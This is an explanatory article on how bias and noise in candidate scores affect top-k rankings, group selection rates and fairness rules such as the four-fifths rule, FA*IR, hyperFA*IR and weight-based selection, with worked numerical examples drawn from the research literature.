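# How errors in candidate scores affect fair rankings and group representation

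## Rankings, scores and two kinds of fairness guarantee

Employers, universities and online platforms often have more candidates than places. They commonly score every candidate, sort the list and take the people at the top. The score may come from an exam, an interview panel, a grade average or a machine-learning model that processes résumés. It stands in for something the selector cannot see at the time, such as how well a person will do the job. Because the scores contain errors, some people near the top of the list do not belong there, and others who do are not selected. The errors can also change how many men and women, or local and foreign applicants, are selected. Many selectors add a rule about how many people are chosen from each group, and many researchers now study what such a rule can still guarantee when the scores are wrong.

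Suppose a selector must choose k of n candidates. The top k are the k highest-ranked candidates. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its candidates who get a place, and its group share is the fraction of all places that go to its members. For example, suppose 40 applicants from group A and 60 from group B compete for 20 places, and group A gets five. Group A's share is 25 percent, but its selection rate is 12.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for group B. How errors in the scores affect these numbers depends on the kind of error and on the rule that turns scores into places.

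### What a score contains

True quality, written W, is the qualification the selector wants to know but cannot observe directly. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) describes a job applicant's merit as future performance over a period of time, which the employer can estimate only from grades, test scores, letters and interviews. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect tests, because later performance depends partly on chance.

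The observed score equals true quality plus error, and the error has a systematic part and a random part. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, write this as

score = W − β + σε

The term β is the bias against the candidate's group, a fixed amount subtracted from every member's score (a negative β would raise their scores). The term ε is drawn at random for each candidate from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Multiplying it by σ sets the size of the noise. If β is 3 points and σ is 5, a member whose true quality is 70 will score 67 on average, and between 62 and 72 about two times in three.

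Both β and σ can differ between groups. When σ differs, the model has differential variance. According to Emelianov and colleagues, this can happen because some groups perform more variably on a given test, or because the selector knows less about one group, as when recruiters judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from foreign ones. The group with the noisier scores need not be the minority.

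Noise and bias call for different remedies. If each candidate takes four independent tests and the selector averages the results, σ falls by half but β doesn't change. To remove β, the selector has to estimate it, usually by comparing scores with a later record of how people performed. Emelianov and colleagues are fairly hopeful about correcting bias in this way, but call differing variances "mostly inevitable and hardly fixable". That seems too pessimistic for selectors who can test the noisier group again, though many cannot.

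Reliability puts the noise in proportion. It is the share of the variance of observed scores that comes from true quality:

reliability = η² / (η² + σ²)

where η is the spread (standard deviation) of true quality within the group. With η at 10 points and σ at 5, reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. Raise the noise to 10 points and it drops to 0.5. Bias does not appear in the formula at all, so a test that takes 20 points off every member of a group can still be perfectly reliable within that group. Reliability also depends on who sits the test. The same noise of 5 points gives a reliability of only 0.5 in a group whose true quality has a spread of 5, although the test measures each person just as precisely as before.

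### Errors near the cutoff

An error in a score changes who is selected only if it moves a candidate across the cutoff. Here are five candidates for two places, with their true qualities and the scores that two different errors would produce.

| Candidate | Group | True quality | Scores if Cleo gains 3 points | Scores if Eve gains 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ben | B | 78 | 78 | 78 |
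| Cleo | A | 76 | 79 | 76 |
| Dan | B | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Eve | A | 50 | 50 | 53 |

Ada and Ben would get the two places if candidates were ranked by true quality. If an error adds three points to Cleo's score, she moves ahead of Ben, and group A's share of the places rises from zero to half. Adding three points to Eve's score instead changes nothing, and neither does taking ten points from Ada's, because she would still come first. If Ben and Cleo were in the same group, the error in Cleo's score would still make Ben lose his place, but the group shares would stay the same.

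Bias can produce the same outcome. If the test scores everyone in group B 3 points too low, Ben falls to 75 and Cleo again takes the second place, though this time her score is accurate. The selector could not tell from one list of scores which kind of error had occurred. A second test might help, because it would score group B too low again, while Cleo would probably not get lucky twice.

When the order of a list matters as well as who is on it, a small scoring error can change the outcome for any two candidates with close scores, not just those near the cutoff. Under the US guidelines on employee selection, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC (2024)) administers with other agencies, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by it.

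### Rules that turn scores into places

The simplest rule is group-blind ranking, which means sorting everyone by observed score, regardless of group, and taking the top k. A selector may do this because the law or a policy forbids using group membership, or because nobody knows how the errors differ between groups.

A selector who does know can use expected-quality ranking, which the technical papers call Bayesian-optimal. It replaces each score with the best estimate of true quality given the score and the group:

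expected quality = reliability × (score + β) + (1 − reliability) × group mean

An unbiased score of 80 in a group whose mean true quality is 60 gives an estimate of 76 if the score's reliability is 0.8, and 70 if it is 0.5. The noisier the score, the closer the estimate is to the group mean, and with pure noise every member of the group gets the mean as their estimate. To apply this rule, a selector must know the mean and spread of true quality in each group, and the size of each group's bias and noise. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) treated the rule as an ideal that no selector could carry out in practice, but in their 2021 paper they treat it as a natural choice for a selector who has the data.

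Other rules directly constrain how many people are selected from each group. The equal-rate rule, or demographic parity, requires selecting the same fraction of each group. In the example of 40 and 60 applicants for 20 places, group A would get eight places and group B twelve. Under the looser four-fifths rule, the EEOC generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, though Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the agency as close to scrapping the guidelines that contain the rule. Group A's rate of 12.5 percent would fail because it is only half of group B's 25 percent. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not if they are based on very few people.

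In the guidelines the four-fifths rule is a check on selections that an employer has already made. The theoretical papers turn it into a constraint on the selection itself. Emelianov and colleagues generalise it to the γ-rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least γ times the other's, for some γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule, setting it to 1 gives the equal-rate rule, and setting it to 0 removes the constraint. Because the number of places is fixed, a limit on the ratio of rates translates into a minimum number of places for each group. For group A, with n_A candidates against group B's n_B, the minimum is

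k × γ × n_A / (n_B + γ × n_A)

With γ at 0.8, the example gives 6.96 for group A and 10.9 for group B, which round up to seven and eleven places. The selector fills those places with the highest scorers in each group, then gives the last two to the highest-scoring candidates left. The Rooney rule, which began with the hiring of American football coaches, is cruder because it requires only one interviewee from the underrepresented group, however long the shortlist.

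In a very large pool, chance variation in the group shares disappears, and each of these rules amounts to setting a cutoff score for each group. Group-blind ranking uses the same cutoff for both groups. The equal-rate rule sets each group's cutoff at the same percentile of that group's scores. Expected-quality ranking sets the cutoffs so that candidates at the cutoff have the same estimated true quality in both groups. Most mathematical work on the subject studies this large-pool limit because it is much easier to analyze than a finite list.

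### Minimum shares down the list

A minimum share sets a lower limit on a group's places and lets the group take more. Some definitions add an upper limit. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026), a paper on combining several rankings into one, sets both limits for every group in the top k.

A minimum for the top k as a whole does not constrain the order within it. Group A's seven places out of 20 could all be places 14 to 20, and a recruiter who stopped at ten would see nobody from that group. Real lists are uneven in this way. For *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017) collected search results for "economist" from XING, a job platform used mainly in German-speaking countries, and found that women made up 27 percent of the top 40 but 10 percent of the top ten. Their algorithm, also called FA\*IR, requires a minimum at every prefix of the ranking, that is, in the top one, the top two, the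 top three and so on down to k. It has become the standard example of this approach.

The user supplies a target proportion p for a protected group, the group whose representation the rule is meant to secure. The target may come from a voluntary commitment or from a law, such as Spain's requirement that women make up at least 40 percent of candidates in larger voting districts. At each position in the ranking, FA\*IR counts the protected candidates so far. It then calculates the probability of getting that many or fewer if each position were filled at random, with probability p of going to a protected candidate. If the result is 10 percent or less, the ranking fails at that position. The user can change this 10 percent threshold, called the significance level.

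With a target of one half, the test compares the number of protected candidates in the top ten with the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses. Two heads or fewer come up in 56 of 1,024 cases, about 5.5 percent, so two protected candidates are too few. Three heads or fewer come up about 17 percent of the time, so three candidates are enough. The minimum is therefore three, below the five that a target of one half might suggest, because the test allows any shortfall that chance could plausibly explain. By the same calculation, the ranking needs one protected candidate by position 4, a second by position 7, a third by position 9 and a fourth by position 12.

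These figures are not corrected for multiple tests. A ranking must pass the test at every position, so it has many chances to fail. A list built by fair coin tosses would fall below the minimum somewhere in its first ten places about 13 percent of the time, more than the intended 10, and the failure rate rises with the length of the list. Zehlike and colleagues calculate a stricter significance level for each test so that the whole ranking has the intended error rate. For a list of 100 with a target of one half, that level is about 2 percent instead of 10, and the minimum for the top ten drops from three to two.

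Once the minimum counts are set, the algorithm sorts protected and other candidates into two queues by score. At each position, it takes the first candidate in the protected queue if the minimum requires another protected candidate. Otherwise, it takes whichever queue's first candidate has the higher score. The coin-toss model assumes that the supply of candidates never runs down. A later variant, *hyperFA\*IR* (2025), drops this assumption for finite pools.

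### Counting people and judging merit

FA\*IR's minimum counts are a representation guarantee, which concerns how many members of each group appear in the top k. A merit-based guarantee concerns how truly qualified candidates are treated. In the example with five candidates, if the selector had to give one of the two places to group A, either Cleo or Eve would satisfy the rule. If Cleo had a bad day and Eve a lucky one, and this swapped their scores, Eve would get the place. The count would still be right, but Cleo, with a true quality of 76, would have lost to Eve, with a true quality of 50.

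Score errors affect the two guarantees differently. A guarantee about group counts depends only on group labels and positions, so score errors cannot break it, although wrong group labels could. A merit-based guarantee depends on W, which the selector never sees, so in practice it has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Singh and colleagues propose that if A has at least as much merit as B with some probability, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability. For example, if two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, the gap is weak evidence that the first is better. Always ranking her first would therefore be unfair to the second, and a fair policy would sometimes reverse them. This guarantee is only as good as the probabilities used, which become less decisive when the scores contain noise of known size and wrong when they contain a bias that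 nobody has noticed.

FA\*IR takes qualifications into account by keeping each group in order of score and passing over a better-qualified candidate only when a minimum count requires it. But "better-qualified" here means higher-scoring, and its proofs of optimality concern observed scores. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that flight hours are a reasonable measure of a pilot, but that Black pilots who have had fewer chances to fly will have fewer hours.

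The measures researchers use to grade finished rankings divide in the same way. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) compared eleven of them in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*. Several use only group membership and position. One of these, exposure, weights each position by the attention it is likely to attract (1 for first place, 0.5 for third, 1/3 for seventh) and averages the weights over a group. Others divide a group's exposure by its average relevance, meaning how well qualified its members are, so that a better-qualified group is due more attention. Schumacher and colleagues note that relevance is often unknown and has to be estimated by a learning algorithm. Suppose a group's true average is 60 and a biased model estimates it at 54. A ranking that gives the group 10 percent less exposure than its merit warrants will then be rated as fair.

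One way around this is to test ranking methods on data that includes candidates' true skill levels, which an employer reviewing real applications doesn't have. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) scores each ranking against these true levels, without giving them to the ranking methods, and measures exposure separately.

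## Theory: how score errors change group shares when no fairness rule applies

If a selector takes the top scorers with no rule about groups, a group's share of the places depends on how many of its members score above the cutoff. Bias against a group lowers that number, while noise can raise or lower it. In all the worked cases below, 1,000 candidates from group A and 1,000 from group B compete for 200 places, so 10 percent get in. True quality follows a normal distribution with a spread of 1 in each group, so a difference of 0.5 would be 5 points on an exam where true quality has a spread of 10 points. The head counts are averages, and any single round would differ a little by chance.

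With the score model from the previous section, each group's selection rate is

selection rate = 1 − Φ((cutoff − μ + β) / √(η² + σ²))

Here μ is the group's mean true quality, and β, η and σ are again its bias, spread of true quality and spread of noise. Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z, so Φ(0) is one half. The square root is the spread of the observed scores. Noise makes this wider than the spread of true quality. The cutoff is the score at which the two groups together fill exactly 200 places.

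### Equal noise, unequal averages

Suppose true quality averages 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the scores are perfectly accurate. The cutoff is then 1.57, and 58 members of group A and 142 of group B get in. Group A's share is 29 percent.

Adding noise with a spread of 1 to every score lowers the reliability to 0.5. The cutoff rises to 2.09 because lucky errors push more people to high scores. Group A now gets 70 places and group B 130, so group A's share rises to 35 percent.

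The noise has widened the spread of scores from 1 to 1.41 without changing either group's average, so the gap of 0.5 between the averages is now 0.35 times the spread. With noise of 3, the gap is 0.16 times the spread, and group A's share is 43 percent. As the noise grows further, the ranking becomes closer to random, and group A's share approaches the 50 percent it has in the applicant pool.

Score errors raise group A's places from 58 to 70, which looks like an improvement judged by group shares alone, but they hurt the group's best candidates. Of the 58 who would get in on accurate scores, only 27 still do. The other 43 places go to members whose true quality is below the cutoff for accurate scores. A group A candidate with a true quality of 2 was certain of a place before and now has a 46 percent chance, while one with a true quality of 1 goes from no chance to 14 percent. The average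 true quality of the group A members who get in falls from 2.0 to 1.4.

### Equal averages, unequal noise

In the next case, the groups are equally qualified, with true quality averaging 0 in both, and no scores are biased. The noise has a spread of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, which gives reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Under group-blind ranking, the cutoff is 1.62. Group A, whose scores are less accurate, gets 126 of the 200 places (63 percent), and group B gets 74. Group B's selection rate is less than three-fifths of group A's, so the result would fail the four-fifths rule.

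Group A gets more of the places because its scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.41 against 1.12 for the other group. More of its members therefore have very high or very low scores, and when the cutoff is well above the average, more of them pass it. Group A's share grows as places get scarcer. If only 1 percent of candidates get in, it takes more than 80 percent of the places.

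If the selector accepts more than half of all candidates, the cutoff is below the average. Suppose the selector accepts 90 percent. Because the bell curve is symmetric, group A now makes up 63 percent of the people rejected, and its share of the places is a little under half. When the selector accepts exactly half, the cutoff is at the common average and the selection rates are equal. Emelianov and colleagues proved that this crossover at one half holds for any two noise levels, provided that true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and neither group's scores are biased.

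Group sizes do not affect which group has the higher rate. If group A made up only 20 percent of the pool, it would still get about 29 percent of the places. In their 2020 paper, Emelianov and colleagues accept that it may seem odd for a minority to gain from being measured badly. In the later paper they argue that when a minority's scores are noisy because the selector has little data on it, group-blind ranking usually does not describe what the selector does. Such a selector would give less weight to less informative scores.

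### The same scores under expected-quality ranking

A selector who knows the noise levels can use expected-quality ranking. When both group averages are 0, the selector multiplies each score by its reliability, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A score of 2 from group A becomes an estimate of 1.0, and a score of 1.3 from group B becomes 1.04, so the group B candidate now ranks higher.

This reverses the result. The estimates have a spread of 0.71 in group A and 0.89 in group B, so group B now gets more of the top places, 126 compared with 74 for group A. A member of group A needs a raw score of 2.05 to get in, while a member of group B needs 1.28.

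The groups' counts of 126 and 74 swap between the two rankings because the spread of the estimates in a group is η² divided by the spread of its scores. If η is the same in both groups, a group whose scores are 1.26 times as spread out has estimates that are less spread out by the same factor. An equal-rate rule would give each group 100 places, halfway between the two rankings. This is why quotas can raise the quality of those selected under one ranking and lower it under the other.

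Here are the chances that a candidate gets in under each rule, by group and true quality.

| Rule | Group A's share | True quality 2, group A | True quality 2, group B | True quality 1, group A | True quality 1, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind ranking | 63% | 65% | 78% | 27% | 11% |
| Expected-quality ranking | 37% | 48% | 93% | 15% | 29% |

A very good candidate is worse off in the noisier group under both rules, even when that group takes most of the places. Group-blind ranking gives group A's extra places to people with lower true quality who had lucky scores. Expected-quality ranking removes many of these people, but only by requiring a higher score from everyone in the group, including candidates who deserve a place.

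The idea comes from economics. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described an employer who sees an imperfect test score and pays each worker according to expected productivity. Emelianov and colleagues credit Phelps with the case in which workers of different races are equally productive but the employer measures one race less precisely. Aigner and Cain describe his assumptions differently in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). They say Phelps gave both groups the same noise in most of the paper, and assumed that black workers had lower average skill and that their true skill varied more. Equal noise and a wider spread of skill would make the test more reliable for black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam, had predicted college grades less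 well for black students. They worked out the opposite case, which matches the example here, with equal average skill and a less reliable test for black workers.

In Aigner and Cain's version, black workers with above-average scores earn less than white workers with the same scores, and black workers with below-average scores earn more. These differences offset each other, so average pay is the same in both groups. Aigner and Cain concluded that the model does not show discrimination between groups, because each group's pay matches its productivity.

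That conclusion depends on everyone having a job. If the employer hires only from the top, the low scorers who would have gained are never hired, so only the losses remain. Aigner and Cain called this the "selection-truncation model" and credited the idea to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In their extreme example, the test measures skill perfectly for white workers but gives no information about black workers' skill, and hiring is profitable only if a worker's expected skill is above average. The employer hires half the white workers and none of the black workers, even though skill has the same distribution in both groups. They thought the model suited college admissions better than the labour market, and it also applies to any top-k ranking.

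An employer who dislikes risk would widen the gap. In the example, the variance in true quality that remains after the employer sees the score is 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. If the employer subtracts half of that variance from each estimate, group A's share drops from 37 to 29 percent. Aigner and Cain doubted that such discounts could be large in practice. Big firms can absorb a few hiring mistakes, employers who mind risk less would compete for the undervalued workers, and a large discount would give test makers a reason to build better tests for the undervalued group.

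### Adding bias

Suppose the scores in group A are too low by 0.5 on average, as well as being noisier. Under group-blind ranking, group A's share falls from 63 to 46 percent. With a bias of 0.38 instead, each group would get 100 places, but a candidate with a true quality of 2 would have a 57 percent chance of selection in group A and an 87 percent chance in group B. Equal shares are therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because noise and bias can cancel out in the group totals without cancelling out for individuals.

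Emelianov and colleagues give the general condition. Let A be the group whose scores are more spread out. Under group-blind ranking, A has the higher selection rate if and only if

α < Φ((Δμ − Δβ) / Δσ̂)

The left side, α, is the fraction of all candidates who get in. On the right, each Δ means group A's value minus group B's:

- Δμ is the difference in mean true quality. If group A is better on average, the right side rises and A has the higher rate over a wider range of selection sizes.
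- Δβ is the difference in bias. It has a minus sign because bias against A lowers its scores. A bias that affects both groups equally drops out.
- Δσ̂ is the difference in the spread of observed scores, which includes both true quality and noise. It determines how much a difference in averages matters.

With equal averages and equal bias, the right side is Φ(0), or one half, the same crossover as in the unbiased case. With a bias of 0.5 against group A and the noise levels used above, it is Φ(−0.5/0.296), or about 4.6 percent. Group A would have the higher rate only when less than that share of candidates got in, because its wide spread of scores would then outweigh the bias. If the bias were against group B instead, group A would have the higher rate as long as fewer than about 95 percent of candidates got in.

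If the spreads are almost equal, Δσ̂ is close to zero and the right side is close to 0 or 1. The group with the higher average score then has the higher rate at nearly every selection size, as it does when the noise is equal.

The condition depends only on the difference between Δμ and Δβ. A group that is truly 0.5 worse on average and a group that is equally good but scored 0.5 too low will have the same selection rates under group-blind ranking, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which case applies. If the tests were otherwise accurate, the underscored group would get 29 percent of the places, and adding equal noise would again raise this to 35 percent.

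For expected-quality ranking the condition has no bias term, because a selector who knows the bias adds it back. Aigner and Cain had already dismissed a constant bias as harmless for this reason. The group whose estimates are less spread out has the lower selection rate if and only if

α < Φ(Δμ / Δσ̃)

where Δμ and Δσ̃ are that group's mean and spread of estimates minus the other group's. Since Δσ̃ is negative, a higher true average makes the right side smaller. It may not make it small enough. If group A's true average were 0.2 above group B's, with the same noise as before, the right side would be about 14 percent. Group A would still have the lower selection rate when 10 percent get in, although its members are better on average.

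### When candidates choose how hard to work

The results so far treat true quality as fixed, but applicants study, practise and take courses, and how much they do depends on how the selector will judge them. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who each choose an effort level. Effort sets a candidate's average true quality, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort level. Every selected candidate receives the same reward, and the selector uses expected-quality ranking.

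If the reward is large and effort is equally hard for both groups, members of the group with noisier scores work harder on average, and the group with accurate scores has the lower selection rate. This is the opposite of the result with fixed quality. If the reward is small, the group with noisier scores has the lower rate, as it does with fixed quality, as long as few enough candidates are selected.

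If the reward is large and one group has a higher cost of effort, perhaps because its members can't afford preparatory courses, that group has the lower selection rate regardless of noise levels. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that this is why groups with accurate scores often aren't at a disadvantage in practice, since groups with noisy scores usually also face higher costs. That seems plausible, but it also means that selection rates in a high-stakes exam may be very weak evidence about noise.

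In an older model by the economists Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, workers in the noisier group make less effort and earn less on average. The difference may arise because everyone in their model has a job and the wage rises with each extra point of estimated quality, while a selection gives a fixed prize to those above the cutoff and nothing to anyone else.

Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study an institution that approves or rejects applicants based on a noisy signal of their effort. Effort is easier for good applicants but does not improve their quality, as with drilling for a test. Groups with noisier tests have lower approval rates, yet the institution may prefer to invite applications from them. An accurate test makes drilling more likely to lead to approval, so more unqualified people do it, while a noisy test discourages them. This result does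 not contradict the model with large rewards, because here the number of places is not fixed and effort is wasted.

Group shares can also diverge when the scores contain no error. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a selection in which one group expects to gain less from a place, for instance because its members earn lower wages afterwards. Suppose that everyone has the same ability, and that the value of a place is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among members of group B but only from 0 to 0.9 among members of group A. In a large pool, candidates can predict the score they will need, and they work to reach it only if a place is worth more to them than the effort. When 10 percent get in, group A's share is about 26 percent. This 10 percent difference in expected value has a larger effect than any of the noise levels in the earlier cases.

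### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The assumption that true quality and noise are normally distributed matters most at the very top of the list. If both are normal, the noisier group's share under group-blind ranking approaches 100 percent as places become extremely scarce. Some kinds of achievement, such as citations, have a much heavier tail, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. If true quality has such a tail and the noise is normal, the very highest scorers owe their rank to exceptional true quality, and the noisier group's share moves back toward its share of the pool.

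Emelianov and colleagues simulated 10,000 candidates with three non-normal distributions of true quality, one of them heavy-tailed, before using Indian exam scores. For small selections, the direction of the results held, with group-blind ranking selecting more candidates from the noisier group and expected-quality ranking selecting fewer. But the simulations were a fairly weak test of non-normality. The noise in that group was always more than three times as large as the spread of true quality, so its scores were close to normal even though true quality was not. The crossover at exactly one half also depends on symmetry, and skewed distributions would move it.

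The large-pool calculation is a smaller concern. In simulations with 50 and 100 candidates, Emelianov and colleagues found that the average quality of those selected was close to what the formulas predict. A single short list can still differ a lot from the average. With 20 places and 200 applicants, group-blind ranking in the unequal-noise case gives group A about 13 places on average, but 10 or 15 would not be unusual.

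Expected-quality ranking is sensitive to mistakes about noise levels. In the example, the true reliability of group A's scores is 0.5. A selector who believes it is 0.63 will give the two groups equal shares. One who believes it is 0.8, the same as for group B, will shrink all scores equally and produce the group-blind list, giving group A 63 percent instead of 37. Selectors are most likely to make this mistake with people they have seldom judged. Emelianov and colleagues point out that only one of France's 40 top companies had a woman as chief executive between 2016 and 2020, which leaves recruiters little evidence on how well their judgments of female candidates predict performance.

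Outsiders trying to detect bias have even less information, because they don't know what the selector believed. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reports some progress, as newer generalisations of Phelps's model support tests for bias that don't depend on one particular account of how selectors learn about candidates.

The two rankings disagree because of the assumption that true quality has the same spread in both groups. Suppose instead that the noise is 0.5 in both groups, but true quality has a spread of 1.5 in group A and 1 in group B. Group A's scores are still more spread out, and group-blind ranking gives it 69 percent of the places. Expected-quality ranking gives it 75 percent, because the extra spread comes from true quality. Emelianov and colleagues note that differences in the variability of men's and women's test scores could come from true quality,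 from measurement, or more likely from both, and that the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Testing the same people twice would help, because noisier scores would produce larger differences between each person's two results, while a wider range of true quality would not.

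## Theory: what quotas and minimum shares still guarantee

Under group-blind ranking, score errors change both the group shares and who gets in. A quota fixes the shares in advance, so errors can change only which members of each group get in.

### Why the counts hold

If a rule reserves m places for group A and fills them from a list of group A's candidates in order of score, errors in the scores can change who gets those places, but group A still gets m of them. In the running example of 2,000 candidates for 200 places, the equal-rate rule gives each group 100 places even if every score is random. FA\*IR's minimum counts also hold, because it takes the next protected candidate, however low the score, whenever a minimum count requires one.

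The argument assumes that each group has enough candidates. Zehlike and colleagues guarantee that the whole ranking meets the minimum counts if each group has at least k candidates. With fewer, the top of the ranking meets them but the bottom may not. A pass mark can cause the same shortage. Score errors then matter again, because a bias against group A could leave too few of its members above the mark to fill their places.

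*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that the constraints in FA\*IR contain no notion of merit. The same is true of a LinkedIn method that sets a minimum and a maximum for each group at every position.

Wrong group labels, unlike wrong scores, make the true group counts differ from the quota. If 20 of the 100 people selected as members of group A really belong to group B, and 5 of the 100 selected as members of group B really belong to group A, group A has 85 places instead of 100. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, ran one of LinkedIn's algorithms on race and gender labels that software had guessed from names or faces. The errors could leave the rankings much closer to the original unfair list than to the fair one, and some groups were at a disadvantage only after the correction. Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating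 Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, explain that if the scores already produce proportional shares and the labels are less accurate for one group, a quota that makes the labelled shares proportional pushes the true shares away from proportion. A selector who knows how likely each label is to be right can limit the damage. But Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, proved that no method can guarantee equal representation in the top k with a relative error much smaller than about 1/√k. For a top 100, that is about 10%, so a group limited to 50 places could get 55.

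### When noise decides whether a minimum applies

A minimum share changes the selection only if the group would otherwise fall below it. In the previous section's case where group A's true quality is lower on average, group A gets 58 of the 200 places, or 29 percent, on accurate scores. A 30 percent minimum requires 60, so the selector has to add two members of group A and drop two from group B. With equal noise of 1 in both groups, group A gets 70 places without the minimum, so the minimum has no effect.

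Noise can also trigger a minimum that accurate scores would not. When the groups are equally qualified but group A's scores are noisier, group-blind ranking gives group B only 74 of the 200 places. A 40 percent minimum for each group would then require six more places for group B, which would have received 100 with accurate scores.

FA\*IR's test is more lenient than a fixed minimum because it allows for chance. With a 30 percent target, a single test on the top 200 would accept any count from 52 up, so the ranking by accurate scores, with 58 places for group A, would pass. With a 35 percent target, that ranking fails, while the ranking by noisy scores, with 70 places for group A, passes. If each place had a 35 percent chance of going to group A, the group would get 58 or fewer places only about 4 percent of the time.

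This happens because the test compares the ranking with a random draw, and a ranking by pure noise is a random draw. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, FA\*IR assumes that differences between the groups' scores are an artifact of their different circumstances. A random draw is a sensible benchmark under that assumption, but using it rewards a selector for using less informative scores, as long as they are equally uninformative for both groups.

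The draw in FA\*IR also treats the pool as endless, whereas *hyperFA\*IR* draws without replacement. With ten applicants, three of them protected, the first place has a 3 in 10 chance of going to a protected candidate. Once one protected and one other applicant are in, the chance for the next place is 2 in 8. The number of protected candidates in the top k then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

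P(x protected in the top k) = C(n_p, x) × C(n − n_p, k − x) / C(n, k)

Here n is the size of the pool, n_p is the number of protected candidates in it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a.

The two versions can disagree on a small pool. In the first section's example, group A had 40 of the 100 applicants and got five of the 20 places. Twenty independent draws, each with a 40 percent chance of picking someone from group A, produce five or fewer members of the group 12.6 percent of the time, so the ranking passes at the usual 10 percent level. Drawing 20 names from the pool without replacement produces five or fewer only 9.9 percent of the time, so the ranking fails and group A needs a sixth place. The difference becomes noticeable when a selector takes more than about a tenth of the pool.

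*hyperFA\*IR* also has to correct for testing at every position. It shuffles the pool many times, finds the position in each shuffled list where the protected group's count is most improbably low, and records that probability. It sets the threshold for each single test at the value that only 10 percent of the shuffled lists reach or fall below. For a full ranking of 100 people, 30 of them protected, the threshold is 1.59 percent. If a ranking fails, FA\*IR's procedure re-orders it using the new minimum counts.

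The method was tried on three groups of students at an elite university, ranked by grade average. In one group of 56, 58 percent came from poorer families, but so few of them were in the upper part of the list that chance alone would produce such a ranking about 4 percent of the time. The ranking failed both versions of the test for fairness. In another group, everyone below roughly the top 70 percent was a man. That ranking failed the hypergeometric test, with a probability of 1.7 percent, but passed the older one.

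Both tests use grades only to set the order, and *hyperFA\*IR* leaves using them further to future work. By design, a university that ranked its students by lottery would pass nine times out of ten. A pass therefore shows that the group pattern is compatible with chance, which is much weaker than showing that the scores treat the groups correctly.

When the target differs from the group's share of the pool, the method gives each protected candidate extra weight in the draw. If 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the target is one half, the weight is 2.33, which makes the first place equally likely to go to either group. As the list gets longer, the expected share falls back toward 30 percent, so the target applies mainly to the top.

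### Choosing weights instead of reserving places

Some selectors prefer not to reserve places because applying different criteria to different groups may be illegal. They can instead apply one formula to everyone and look for score weights that produce acceptable group shares. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) describes an admissions officer who weights grades and test scores equally and finds 150 women and 30 Black applicants in the top 500, but wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. Changing the weights to 54 and 46 percent might be enough. If it isn't, the officer might try 60 and 40.

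The resulting guarantee is weaker than a quota, because it holds only for the scores used to choose the weights. Here are three of the five candidates from the first section, competing for two places, with their scores split into grades and a test. The selector wants at least one person from group A. (Dan and Eve score too low to matter.)

| Candidate | Group | Grades | Test | Equal weights | 60% grades | 60% grades, Ben gains 3 on the test |
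|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ben | B | 70 | 86 | 78 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| Cleo | A | 82 | 70 | 76 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

With equal weights, Ada and Ben get in. Raising the weight on grades to 60 percent puts Cleo ahead of Ben, which meets the target. If Ben then retakes the test and happens to score three points higher, he passes Cleo and group A's share drops from half to zero. A reserved place would have gone to Cleo either way. A college that sets its weights using last year's applicants can miss its target in the same way, because this year's applicants will have different scores and errors.

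The selector could make the formula safer by moving further from equal weights. At 70 percent for grades, Ben would need more than 12 extra points on the test to overtake Cleo, compared with just over two at 60 percent. But a selector who wants to change the weights as little as possible will stop at about 57 percent, where Ben and Cleo tie and the group count depends on how the tie is broken. Cai criticises earlier methods for minimising the change in weights and for ignoring ties. The alternative is to minimise the loss in the selected candidates' total score under the original weights. In this example, every weight on grades above 57 percent selects Ada and Cleo and lowers that total by the same two points out of 168, so the selector can choose one well away from the tie.

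Finding such weights can be very hard when there are more groups and candidates. Cai proved that the problem is NP-hard even with only two score components if there are many protected groups, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from ties, because an algorithm has to determine whether any way of breaking them satisfies all the limits at once. Keeping k small doesn't help much on its own. Under standard conjectures, the worst cases take nearly as long as checking every possible set of k people, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five people from 1,000. But the problem is manageable when both k and the number of groups are small, and Cai's algorithms performed well on real data.

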